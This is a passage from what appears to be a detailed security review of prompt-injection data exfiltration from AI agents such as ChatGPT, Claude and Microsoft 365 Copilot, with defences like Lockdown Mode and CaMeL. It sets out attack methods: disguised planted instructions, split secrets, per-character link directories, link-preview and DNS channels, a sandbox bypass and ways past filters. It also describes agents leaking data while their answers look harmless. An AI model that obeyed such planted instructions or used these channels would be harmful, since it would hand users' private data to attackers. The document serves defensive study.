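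A larger index would mean fewer warnings, but it would also give agents more public addresses to choose from, so each choice could leak more data. The increase is small, because doubling the number of available links adds only one bit to each choice, and an attacker learns nothing from visits they cannot observe. OpenAI therefore has good reason to make the index as complete as it can.

### Products without the check

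Rehberger's last concern was that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the check or use it. He had often seen this happen with security measures at large organisations. It had already happened with url_safe, which ChatGPT's iPhone, Android and macOS apps lacked at release.

By March 2026, OpenAI was using Safe Url for searches and page visits in Deep Research, and for page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser. Bookmarks need checking because opening one later could leak any private data in its address. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, which let ChatGPT create and use small programs, instead ran those programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

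OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has different controls. Developers can give it internet access and choose which sites it may contact and which types of request it may make. OpenAI labels this access "Elevated Risk", its term for features whose dangers the industry has not yet fully addressed. The different controls make sense, since a programming agent may need to download software from addresses that no public page links to. But they mean users can't assume the guarantee for Deep Research applies to every OpenAI product.

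Rehberger's concern has proved justified. PromptArmor described a weakness in how OpenAI's developer platform displayed images in saved conversations. Even Lockdown Mode had a gap in a feature for previewing web pages, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

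## October 2025 to late 2026: Tests of filters, and why prompts that obey the rules get through

Security researchers usually try to break one product and stop once they succeed, so their reports show that a filter can fail, but rarely how often, or whether a different filter would have worked. Lan and colleagues tried to measure both in *Silent Egress*. An agent that used a small model sent a request to the attacker's server in 88.1% of 480 attacks. Newer models resist planted instructions far better, but an attacker who can keep trying succeeds more often than the average rates suggest.

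### 480 attacks on a small model

Lan and colleagues built their agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small model they ran on their own equipment. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the model's context also contained a secret, such as an access key. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connection check, to send the secret to the researchers' server.

The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, its hidden description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction told the model to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

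When the instruction asked for the whole secret, a request went out in 238 of 240 runs. Changing the instruction's position or using redirects made almost no difference.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. The user had asked for a summary and received one. A filter that checks only the final answer would have missed nearly all these leaks, because the data left in an earlier tool call. Stronger models can also leak without the user noticing. In 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from a public competition in which contestants tried to hijack agents without being noticed. They made more than 272,000 attempts, and every model failed at least once.

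The conditions in *Silent Egress* favoured the attacker. The researchers placed the secret directly in the model's context and gave the model almost no rules beyond how to call a tool. But their attack instructions were simple and had little disguise, so a more skilful attacker might have done better. They suggested that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but did not test any. The best recent models have turned out to be much more resistant.

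### A secret in four pieces

A filter that looks for secrets normally examines one request at a time, so an attacker can have the agent send a secret in pieces, which the attacker's server joins. ChatGPT's ban on building links would stop this method because the agent still writes data into each address, but it would not stop ZombieAgent's per-character links.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent sent a request in 185 of 240 runs (77%), compared with 99% for whole secrets. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions competed with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra step gave the model another chance to make a mistake. Spelling out a name one link at a time takes even more steps.

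The researchers also measured Leak@1, which is how often the first request contained sensitive data. It fell from 0.967 for whole secrets to 0.263 for split ones. They present this 73% drop as a gain in stealth, but it may partly reflect failed attacks. Their definition counts any fragment of the secret as sensitive data, so Leak@1 would have been about 0.77 if the first request in every successful split run had carried a fragment. Either the model often sent something other than the secret, or the software that counted leaks did not recognise the short pieces.

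Another figure contradicts the paper's definition of Leak@3, which is the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in any of the first three requests. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, which counts only the first request. For split secrets, however, the paper gives a Leak@3 of 0.158, which is lower than its Leak@1.

The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but gives no value for it. The 77% measures only how often at least one request got out, and the attacker may have received the full secret much less often. In the paper's worked example, the four pieces contain only 16 of the key's 20 characters.

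### What the study's filters were tested on

Lan and colleagues compared eight sets of defences with an undefended agent, using 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Attempts that the defence blocked | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Rule telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
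| Tags marking outside text as data | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Rule and tags together | 56.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of sites | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | none to block | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | none to block | 0% |

The first four rows support the authors' view that asking a model to ignore planted instructions is not enough. The tags alone did not help. Adding them to the rule prevented three more leaks in 30 runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

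The perfect scores for filters outside the model are less informative. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's site that was not on the allowlist, so the allowlist was certain to block it. They did not test sending data through an approved site, although they acknowledge that attackers can do this. The filter for suspicious addresses, which the paper calls "redirect detection", blocked numerical addresses, certain domain endings and words such as "collect", which appears in the address of the paper's sample attack. It did not examine redirects, and an attacker could avoid the blocked words by choosing different ones.

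The results for the two filters that searched for secrets are harder to explain. These filters check a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries to send one. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. The authors suggest that the model avoided random-looking text because the filter was active, but they do not explain how it could have known about the filter. The filter for random-looking text had no requests to block, so its perfect score does not show that it works.

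All these runs used whole secrets. The study therefore doesn't measure how well any filter detects a split one.

### Detecting a split secret

The filters' rules are simple enough that their behavior is predictable. The word filter would miss the four pieces of the paper's sample key because the split breaks up every word the filter looks for. The allowlist would still block the pieces because it checks only a request's destination.

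The filter for random-looking text uses Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters in a string are. If pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per character.

The filter blocked values longer than ten characters if their entropy was above 4.0. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all its characters are different. Because log₂ 16 is 4, no value of 16 characters or fewer can exceed the limit. A piece of four characters has an entropy of at most 2, and a single character has zero.

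The filter would miss the paper's sample key even if it were sent in one piece. The key has 20 characters, but two of them occur three times each, so its entropy is only 3.85 bits per character.

Lowering the limit would catch more secrets but also block more harmless requests, and it would not help with very short pieces. Lan and colleagues instead recommend comparing requests with one another and limiting how many an agent can make in a session. For example, a filter could join all the values an agent has sent to one site and search the combined text for known secrets. This would catch the numbered pieces in their study, and it would also catch ZombieAgent, because each of Radware's addresses ended in the character it stood for.

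An attacker can defeat this by giving the links unrelated names. If a page about gardening stands for "a" and a page about boats stands for "b", joining the addresses does not reveal the secret. The defender can still see an unusual number of requests to one site, but an agent researching a subject may have good reason to read many pages there. The paper also proposes taint tracking, which identifies requests influenced by outside text without having to recognise the data.

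### Why prompts that obey the rules get through

In *Silent Egress*, the agent wrote a secret into a web address, where a good enough filter could have found it. In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT followed its rule against altering links, so the addresses contained no added secret for a filter to find.

Rules like this check the form of a request but not its purpose. An agent reading nine pages for a report could make the same nine requests that spell a name. The requests leak the name because a code matches each link to a character, and that code appears only in the attacker's instructions, which a filter that checks addresses never reads.

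Banning choices that depend on private data would not work either, because users often want agents to make them. An agent that knows where its user lives should open the local weather forecast. An attacker's request to open the page that matches the user's age group looks much the same.

The model reads the instructions, so it could in principle notice the scheme and refuse. Attackers therefore make each step look like part of a routine, legitimate job. Mayraz described his attack on GitHub as a drawing game, and ShadowLeak's email contained a request to search a staff directory. Lan and colleagues point out that safety training often teaches models to refuse openly harmful requests from users, whereas a planted instruction makes the harmful step look helpful.

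Zenity Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with a disguised request for an access key. A model may refuse to hand over a key if the planted text asks for one by name, so the researchers' text asked for an everyday object and described it so that only an access key would match. The agent did not have to knowingly break a rule against sharing keys, because the request never mentioned them. A filter that searches incoming text for words like "password" would have missed the request for the same reason.

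Asking the user to approve each request does not fully solve the problem. *Silent Egress* doubts that most users could tell whether a "connectivity check" is genuine, and frequent requests for approval would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

A disguise has drawbacks for the attacker, though. A code with one link per character needs a long list of links, which is itself suspicious, and complicated instructions fail more often. Filters on addresses cannot exploit these weaknesses, but a well-trained model might, and a classifier that scans incoming text may notice the list even if every address in it is harmless.

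### How well newer models resist

According to developers' recent figures, training and classifiers make planted instructions much less likely to work. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks from its competitions, with goals that include stealing data, destroying data and making payments. Anthropic published results from 1,804 of these attacks in its system card, or test report, for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases. For the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

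Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. PromptArmor's benchmark *FrontierBreach* includes successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has achieved.

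Additional safeguards also help. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. None succeeded with two classifiers turned on, one that looks for planted instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a similar result for Opus 5, with no successes in 129 scenarios.

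These browser results may be too optimistic, because Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. A real attacker can change an attack until it works on the current model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them over 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

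Even adding more fixed attacks can change a score. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic released the model and 4.8% in the later Fable 5.1 report. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and changed some test conditions.

Anthropic also used Shade, a program from Gray Swan that learns to attack models. Gray Swan trained a new version on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without classifiers for planted instructions, 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the classifiers, 12.80% succeeded, but it still broke 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, because an attacker would not normally get to train on the exact task.

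When a classifier flagged a request as dangerous hacking, Anthropic's system passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in this test was on a response from Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that the main model, Fable 5.1, answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against hacking requests therefore made the product more vulnerable to the tested attacks than Fable 5.1 was on its own.

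Such interactions make it hard to compare models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker against Claude models, so its results for other companies' models should be interpreted with caution. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. None of the published averages gives a separate rate for leaks through ready-made links.

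### What an attacker gains by trying again

If an attack has a chance p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% means that attacks succeed 2.87% of the time on average. At that rate, an attacker would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a better than even chance in 24.

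Real attempts are not fully independent, because some tasks resist every version of an attack. The table compares the formula with test results. Its figures for two older models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
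|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, but the rate for a single attempt underestimates it by much more. An average also doesn't show differences between tasks. A 2% success rate could mean that the attack works on one attempt in 50 at every task, or that it always works on one task in 50 and never on the rest. After 200 attempts at each task, the attacker would have broken about 98% of the tasks in the first case and 2% in the second.

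Fable 5.1 was between these extremes in its test against the older version of Shade. With classifiers on, only 2.05% of attempts succeeded, but those attempts broke 18 of the 40 scenarios. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, therefore reports the share of scenarios that an attacker can break with a given number of attempts. This is more useful than the success rate per attempt to a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker could get into its system.

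Anthropic notes that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually know less about their target than a test program does, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a public product, where attackers can rehearse on their own accounts, as Radware did with Deep Research, before they send anything to a victim.

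Retrying an attack doesn't help if a fixed rule covers it. An allowlist, for example, blocks an unlisted site every time. But a fixed rule won't stop a prompt that obeys it, and the defence then depends on the model and its classifiers.

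## February to December 2026: Leaks through previews, messages, followed links and name lookups

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a website could learn a Claude user's name, employer and home town from the links that Claude opened on it. Claude's web-fetching tool refused any address that the model had made up, but it followed links on pages it had already read. In several other attacks that year, data leaked when a chat app previewed a link, an email program displayed an image or a server processed a saved file, without the agent contacting the attacker's site.

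### The rule behind web_fetch

Claude's chat assistant has a memory of the user's past conversations and a tool called web_fetch, which reads web pages. Together they meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. As a protection, Anthropic intended web_fetch to open an address only if it exactly matched one that the user had typed or that Anthropic's search tool had returned (Willison, 2026). If instructions on a page led Claude to add the user's recent answers to an address, the tool would not open the result. Willison had been impressed by this design.

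The tool also accepted addresses from a third source, links on pages it had already fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* describes the same three sources. *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb's commentary on Paul's attack, says that following links was meant to let Claude browse sites with several pages. For example, a user could give Claude the contents page of a manual, and Claude could open the relevant chapter.

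This exception let a site's owner decide which addresses Claude could open. Once a user or a search had led Claude to one page, that page could contain any links the owner liked, and each linked page could add more. ChatGPT's url_safe had a similar fault in 2024. OpenAI's newer check against a public index avoids it.

### A coffee shop with a directory of names

Paul published the attack on 9 July as *The Memory Heist*. The website appeared to belong to a coffee shop. Programs that request a web page usually send a label identifying themselves, and Paul's server showed the malicious text only when the label was Claude's. A user who opened the same page in a browser would have seen nothing wrong.

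According to the text, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from abuse, needed to know whom the assistant was working for. The text instructed Claude to find its user's profile in an alphabetical directory, going letter by letter because web_fetch could only follow links. The excuse was effective partly because this limit was real. Claude could not write a name into an address, so the attacker had a plausible reason to ask it to spell the name out.

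Claude opened the link for the first letter and received a page of links for the second, and so on. According to dyb, each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so "ayush-paul" took ten requests after the first page. Claude also spelled out Paul's employer and home town. Paul had never told Claude the town, but Claude inferred that it was Charlotte from the name of a high school hackathon.

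That inference limits the value of dyb's advice to read Claude's stored memories and delete anything sensitive. A user who looked for a home town in the list would not have found one.

The attack worked on a real account in Paul's test, but neither Willison nor dyb says how many attempts it took. A month later, Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) demonstrated a way to automatically test other agents for the same weakness.

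### Why the path kept the letters in order

In ZombieAgent, Babo had to prepare a separate set of links for each position in the text so that the letters could be put back in order. Paul's site did not need position numbers, because each address contained all the letters chosen so far. For the name "Anna", the addresses would end in A, AN, ANN and ANNA, which are all different even though both letters occur twice. Claude never needed to open the same address twice, so neither of Rehberger's proposals for ChatGPT, keeping copies of visited pages and banning repeat visits, would have slowed this attack.

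Claude also had to make the requests in order, because only the page for "A" contained the link to the page for "AN". If the entries in the server's log were shuffled, the attacker could sort them by length or just read the longest one. If Claude stopped halfway, the attacker would still have the beginning of the name.

The server can generate each page when Claude requests it, so it doesn't need to store a complete directory. With 27 choices at each step, that directory would have to cover 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible ten-character strings. To spell a ten-character name, Claude sees only 270 links and opens ten of them.

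Each request reveals one choice among 27 links, which is log₂ 27 or 4.75 bits of information. dyb estimates that the name, employer and town came to about 30 characters, which would take about 30 requests and carry 143 bits.

A website that generates pages on request can also adapt them to each choice, whereas ZombieAgent's links all had to be in the email before the attacker knew anything about the victim. After the first few letters of a surname, the site could list common surnames that begin that way, much as Infranet's servers narrowed down a list of popular pages. It could also present a new question based on the previous answer.

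A limit on how many links an agent may follow is also weaker than it looks, because the attacker decides how many links each page has.

### What the repair costs

Anthropic confirmed the problem but did not pay Paul a reward, saying its own staff had already found it. By 15 July, the company had fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from opening links found on pages it had fetched.

Claude can still read the coffee shop's first page, and the false notice might still fool it. But the links in the directory come from neither the user nor a search, so the software doesn't open them, and it doesn't have to recognise that the directory is suspicious. The site receives only one request, for a page that the user or the search had already chosen, and that request reveals nothing from Claude's memory.

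Of the two remaining sources, search results are now easier for an attacker to influence, since anyone can publish pages for a search engine to find. Tenable used pages in Bing's index to spell out data from ChatGPT. To do the same with Claude, an attacker would have to get every page indexed and get Claude's search to return the right ones, which is much harder than putting links on a page.

The fix makes Claude less useful for ordinary reading, because nearly all the links it now has to ignore are harmless. Claude can no longer follow links to the second page of a long article, a chapter in a table of contents or a source cited in a news story. The user has to paste in each address, or Claude has to find the page through a search, which may not return it.

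dyb suggests a compromise in which Claude could follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would make manuals readable again, and a malicious site that turned up in a search could not lead Claude any further. It would not protect a user who had asked Claude to read the malicious site, though, and Paul's site was designed to look harmless to people.

Another of dyb's suggestions is to watch for a rapid series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's attack before Claude had finished the name. But an attacker could evade this check, and other filters that compare addresses, by giving the site's pages unrelated names.

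Paul's attack was the latest of six that dyb lists against Anthropic's products since October 2025, each with its own repair. In June 2026, Anthropic removed Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, from the sites that Claude Code could contact without asking, because it could be used to get data out. dyb argues that such repairs cannot keep up, because each one closes a single channel while every new tool multiplies the possible channels. The six cases show that researchers kept finding new routes, but they don't show how many remain. Some repairs also close more than one route. Removing Claude's ability to follow links, for example, blocks every attack that relies on a directory of links, whatever the pretext.

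### Chat apps that preview links

Many people use AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps often request the linked page to show a preview. In February 2026, PromptArmor warned that these previews can leak data without the user clicking the link. If hidden instructions make an agent write private data into a link to the attacker's site, the app sends the attacker that data when it requests the preview, as soon as the agent replies.

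This request does not pass through a filter on the agent's browsing tool, because the agent has only written a message. If the app has already contacted the site, it also makes no difference whether the user clicks the link, though a developer might have considered links in messages fairly safe because the user had that choice.

PromptArmor put a test online so people could check their own combination of agent and app. Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* lists some of the results. OpenClaw, an agent that people message through chat apps, was vulnerable in Telegram and Discord but safer in WhatsApp and in one Signal setup. In Slack, a bot from the programming company Cursor was vulnerable, while the Claude app was safer.

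The OpenClaw results show that the same agent can be safe in one app and leak in another, while the Slack results show that leaks don't depend on the app alone. A company therefore has to test each combination of agent and app it uses. Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, accounted for the largest share of the preview requests. This may only be because more people tested it, so it is not evidence that Teams was the most dangerous app.

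No single company can fix this. According to TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, PromptArmor places most of the responsibility on messaging platforms and wants them to let developers turn off previews for messages written by AI. Users would lose little, since they could still open the link. Turning previews off also works however the data is encoded, because the app makes no request. Banning agents from building addresses would protect less completely, because an app could still preview ready-made links that the agent chose.

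### An email to the agent's own user

In May 2026, Willison drew attention to a similar leak in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent. It could send emails to its user's inbox without asking for approval, and these emails could contain images from outside websites. Skipping approval seems reasonable when the only recipient already has access to the data, but the user's email program contacted those websites when it loaded the images.

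This was the same image leak that Samoilenko and Rehberger had found in ChatGPT in 2023, but with the image in an email instead of a chat answer. The exemption from approval depended only on who would receive the email. To make the exemption safe, Microsoft would also have to control what the email can contain, for example by removing external images from emails the agent writes.

Asking the user to approve each email would not reliably help, because the image could be invisible.

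### SearchLeak and the value of a click

Varonis's SearchLeak attack became public in June 2026. It used Bing to fetch an image address containing private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and could reach emails as well as files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability (CVE-2026-42824) that month.

Like SearchLeak, Varonis's earlier Reprompt attack on the consumer version of Copilot began when the victim clicked a link that opened Copilot with instructions already entered. The Next Web reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The technique still worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

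Sources disagree widely about how serious SearchLeak was. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft rated it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the attack required the victim to do something. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, rated it 7.5, assuming that the victim did not have to do anything, which does not match the attack Varonis described. TechRadar reported that Microsoft rated it 10 out of 10, but Expert Insights is more convincing because it gives Microsoft's reason for the lower score.

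Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for suspicious-looking links but is weaker here, because this link opened Microsoft's own product. An employee who checked the address would have had little reason to distrust it.

### Data in name lookups

Attacks on Atlassian's assistant Rovo in August and on Salesforce in September also relied on requests that the products' checks did not cover. The Salesforce attack, SalesBleed, used domain-name lookups, the method for which Pearson had published code in 1998.

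Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before a program contacts a website. Suppose a filter refuses to load a page from an unlisted site, but the software looks up the site's name before the filter decides. The filter's records would show a successful block, even though the attacker's name server had already received the name and any data placed in front of the domain.

A domain name can have up to 253 characters, so a single lookup can carry a fair amount of data. An attacker who encodes data with 32 different letters and digits fits five bits into each character, so the 40-character employee record from the ShadowLeak report would need 64 characters.

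As with previews, where the software checks the allowlist matters as much as the rule it applies. To close this route, the software has to compare a name with the allowlist before looking it up, and refuse to look up any name not on the list.

### ReLeak: three more routes out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 3 December 2026, the security company Cato Networks published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Some of the researchers had found EchoLeak in 2025 at Aim Security, which Cato later bought. Like EchoLeak, all three attacks began with an email that Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary question about work, even if the victim had not opened the email.

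In one attack described in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Copilot then put the data in the address of an image. When the victim's browser loaded the image, Bing fetched that address from the attacker's server, as in SearchLeak. Cato reported its attacks between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in June, so the fix evidently did not always stop Bing from fetching attackers' addresses.

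In another attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in it. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and sent the data out. A check on Copilot's answer might not have covered the file's contents. As in EchoLeak, the browser's content security policy did not apply to the servers' request.

The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small Python programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 out of 10. It is also the hardest of the three for a company to plan for, because Microsoft's documentation said outgoing traffic was blocked but the block could be bypassed, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft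 365 Copilot* (2026) points out.

The table compares ReLeak with the year's earlier cases, apart from Rovo and SalesBleed:

| Case | Protection or assumption | How the data left | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Memory Heist | Claude could not open addresses it had made up | Claude chose among links on pages it had read | Anthropic ended link-following by 15 July |
| Link previews | Users decide which links to click | The chat app requested the page for a preview | Varies with the app and the agent |
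| Copilot Cowork | An email to the user needs no approval | The email program loaded an outside image | Unclear |
| SearchLeak | Images come only from approved sites | Bing fetched the attacker's address | June |
| ReLeak, images | Filters block planted instructions | Bing fetched the attacker's address | 15 November |
| ReLeak, files | Filters block planted instructions | Microsoft's servers processed a link in a saved file | 11 November |
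| ReLeak, code | The sandbox has no network access | A program contacted the attacker's server | 17 September |

Microsoft made all three ReLeak repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It took 28 to 50 days to fix the code interpreter, depending on when in the reporting period Cato told it about that flaw, and 87 to 109 days to fix the Bing route.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They considered the underlying weakness unchanged, because Copilot still could not reliably distinguish an outsider's text from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions stopped none of the three attacks. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the dates support part of it. In the 18 months after Microsoft published its EchoLeak advisory, outside researchers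 found at least four more ways to get data out of the same product, including SearchLeak.

### Whether criminals used ReLeak

Some news coverage suggested that real attacks were under way. On 5 December, the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". In security reporting, a campaign usually means a series of attacks by criminals or spies.

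Cato's team created the ReLeak attacks as research, to look for weaknesses in AI systems and develop defences, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Microsoft had fixed all three flaws at least 18 days before Cato published them, and Cato says it knows of no real attack that used them.

Cato's statement that no customers were affected is less reassuring than it would be from Microsoft, because Cato cannot see what happened in other companies' accounts. Microsoft, which did confirm this for EchoLeak, is better placed to check, since the requests in at least two of the three attacks passed through its servers. The subheading of Faisal's article attributes the statement to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it only to Cato.

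## 2025 and 2026: Defences that limit what an agent holding private data may do

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each published a design that tracks private data inside the agent and blocks actions that would send it to someone not allowed to read it. A filter, by contrast, has to recognise a leak among many ordinary requests. In tests, the two designs stopped almost every attack, but the agents completed fewer tasks. To stop a leak through per-character links, a system has to track what the agent's choice of link depended on, as well as what the request contains. Microsoft's design deliberately doesn't track what the choice depended on.

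### Removing one part of the lethal trifecta

The simplest way to prevent theft is to remove one of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out.

An agent without private data can read any website because it has little to leak, but it can't answer a question about the user's email. An agent that reads only trusted text can keep its private data and its internet access, but few sources qualify. Inboxes and shared documents that outsiders can edit don't. An agent that can't send anything out can safely combine private files with a stranger's text, but it can't look up a new page or reply to a message.

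Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept such losses. Their designs prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off for security. A company could, for example, give one agent access to its email and another access to the web. But if the agents exchange text, a hostile instruction can still pass from one to the other, as it did from SearchGPT to ChatGPT in Tenable's attack.

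### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes most of ChatGPT's ways to send data out. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. It also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and prevents ChatGPT from showing images in its answers. OpenAI introduced it for business, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

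A planted instruction in a stored page can still mislead ChatGPT. It could even get ChatGPT to read 36 stored pages in an order that spells a name, but the attacker would not receive any of the requests. The pages must already be stored, because fetching missing ones on demand would show the site which pages ChatGPT chose.

The main drawback is that search results may be old or missing. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting and recommends it for people such as executives and security staff. Willison (2026) praised the setting because its limits do not rely on an AI model that an attacker could deceive. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

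Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and it does not affect Codex's network access. In company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps still work. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises them to consider who can see the effects of each action. Reading from a trusted app creates no visible change, although it may give ChatGPT more private data to leak. Writing to a place that an outsider might see is much riskier, because even a single visible change could reveal a yes-or-no fact.

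### Labels that follow the data

Lockdown Mode applies the same limits whether or not a task involves private data. Information-flow control is more selective. It labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the agent acts.

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands trace this method to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work and a 1977 paper she wrote with Peter Denning. She arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least strict label that satisfies the restrictions of both. Data made from two sources gets that label.

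A label can list the people who may read something. If a system combines data x and y into a summary z, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

where ∩ means the people on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Another label records whether the data is trustworthy, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Security engineers call this spreading of labels taint tracking.

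Before the agent sends data d to a set of recipients R, the system checks that

R ⊆ readers(d),

which means that every recipient is on the list of readers. For a web request, the recipients include the owner of the site. An address containing a private email therefore fails the check. Converting the email to Base64 first, as in ShadowLeak, makes no difference, because the converted text keeps the label.

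Language models make labelling difficult, because nobody can say exactly which parts of the context influenced an answer. The safe approach is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. Every later answer is then labelled private after the model reads one private file, or untrusted after it reads one email from a stranger. *GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much information flows through a model, which could help avoid labelling answers so broadly.

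### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's results by name without seeing them, for example to display "email summary 1".

Google DeepMind's researchers found a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent follows its plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

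The researchers' system, CaMeL, closes this gap by labelling each value. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, describes how a policy uses those records to allow or deny each tool call before it runs. In the example, the interpreter has recorded that Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so the agent can ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

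This design would stop ZombieAgent early in many cases. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. It has no step that opens a web page, and an email cannot add one. The labels matter more when the user's own request involves opening links.

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

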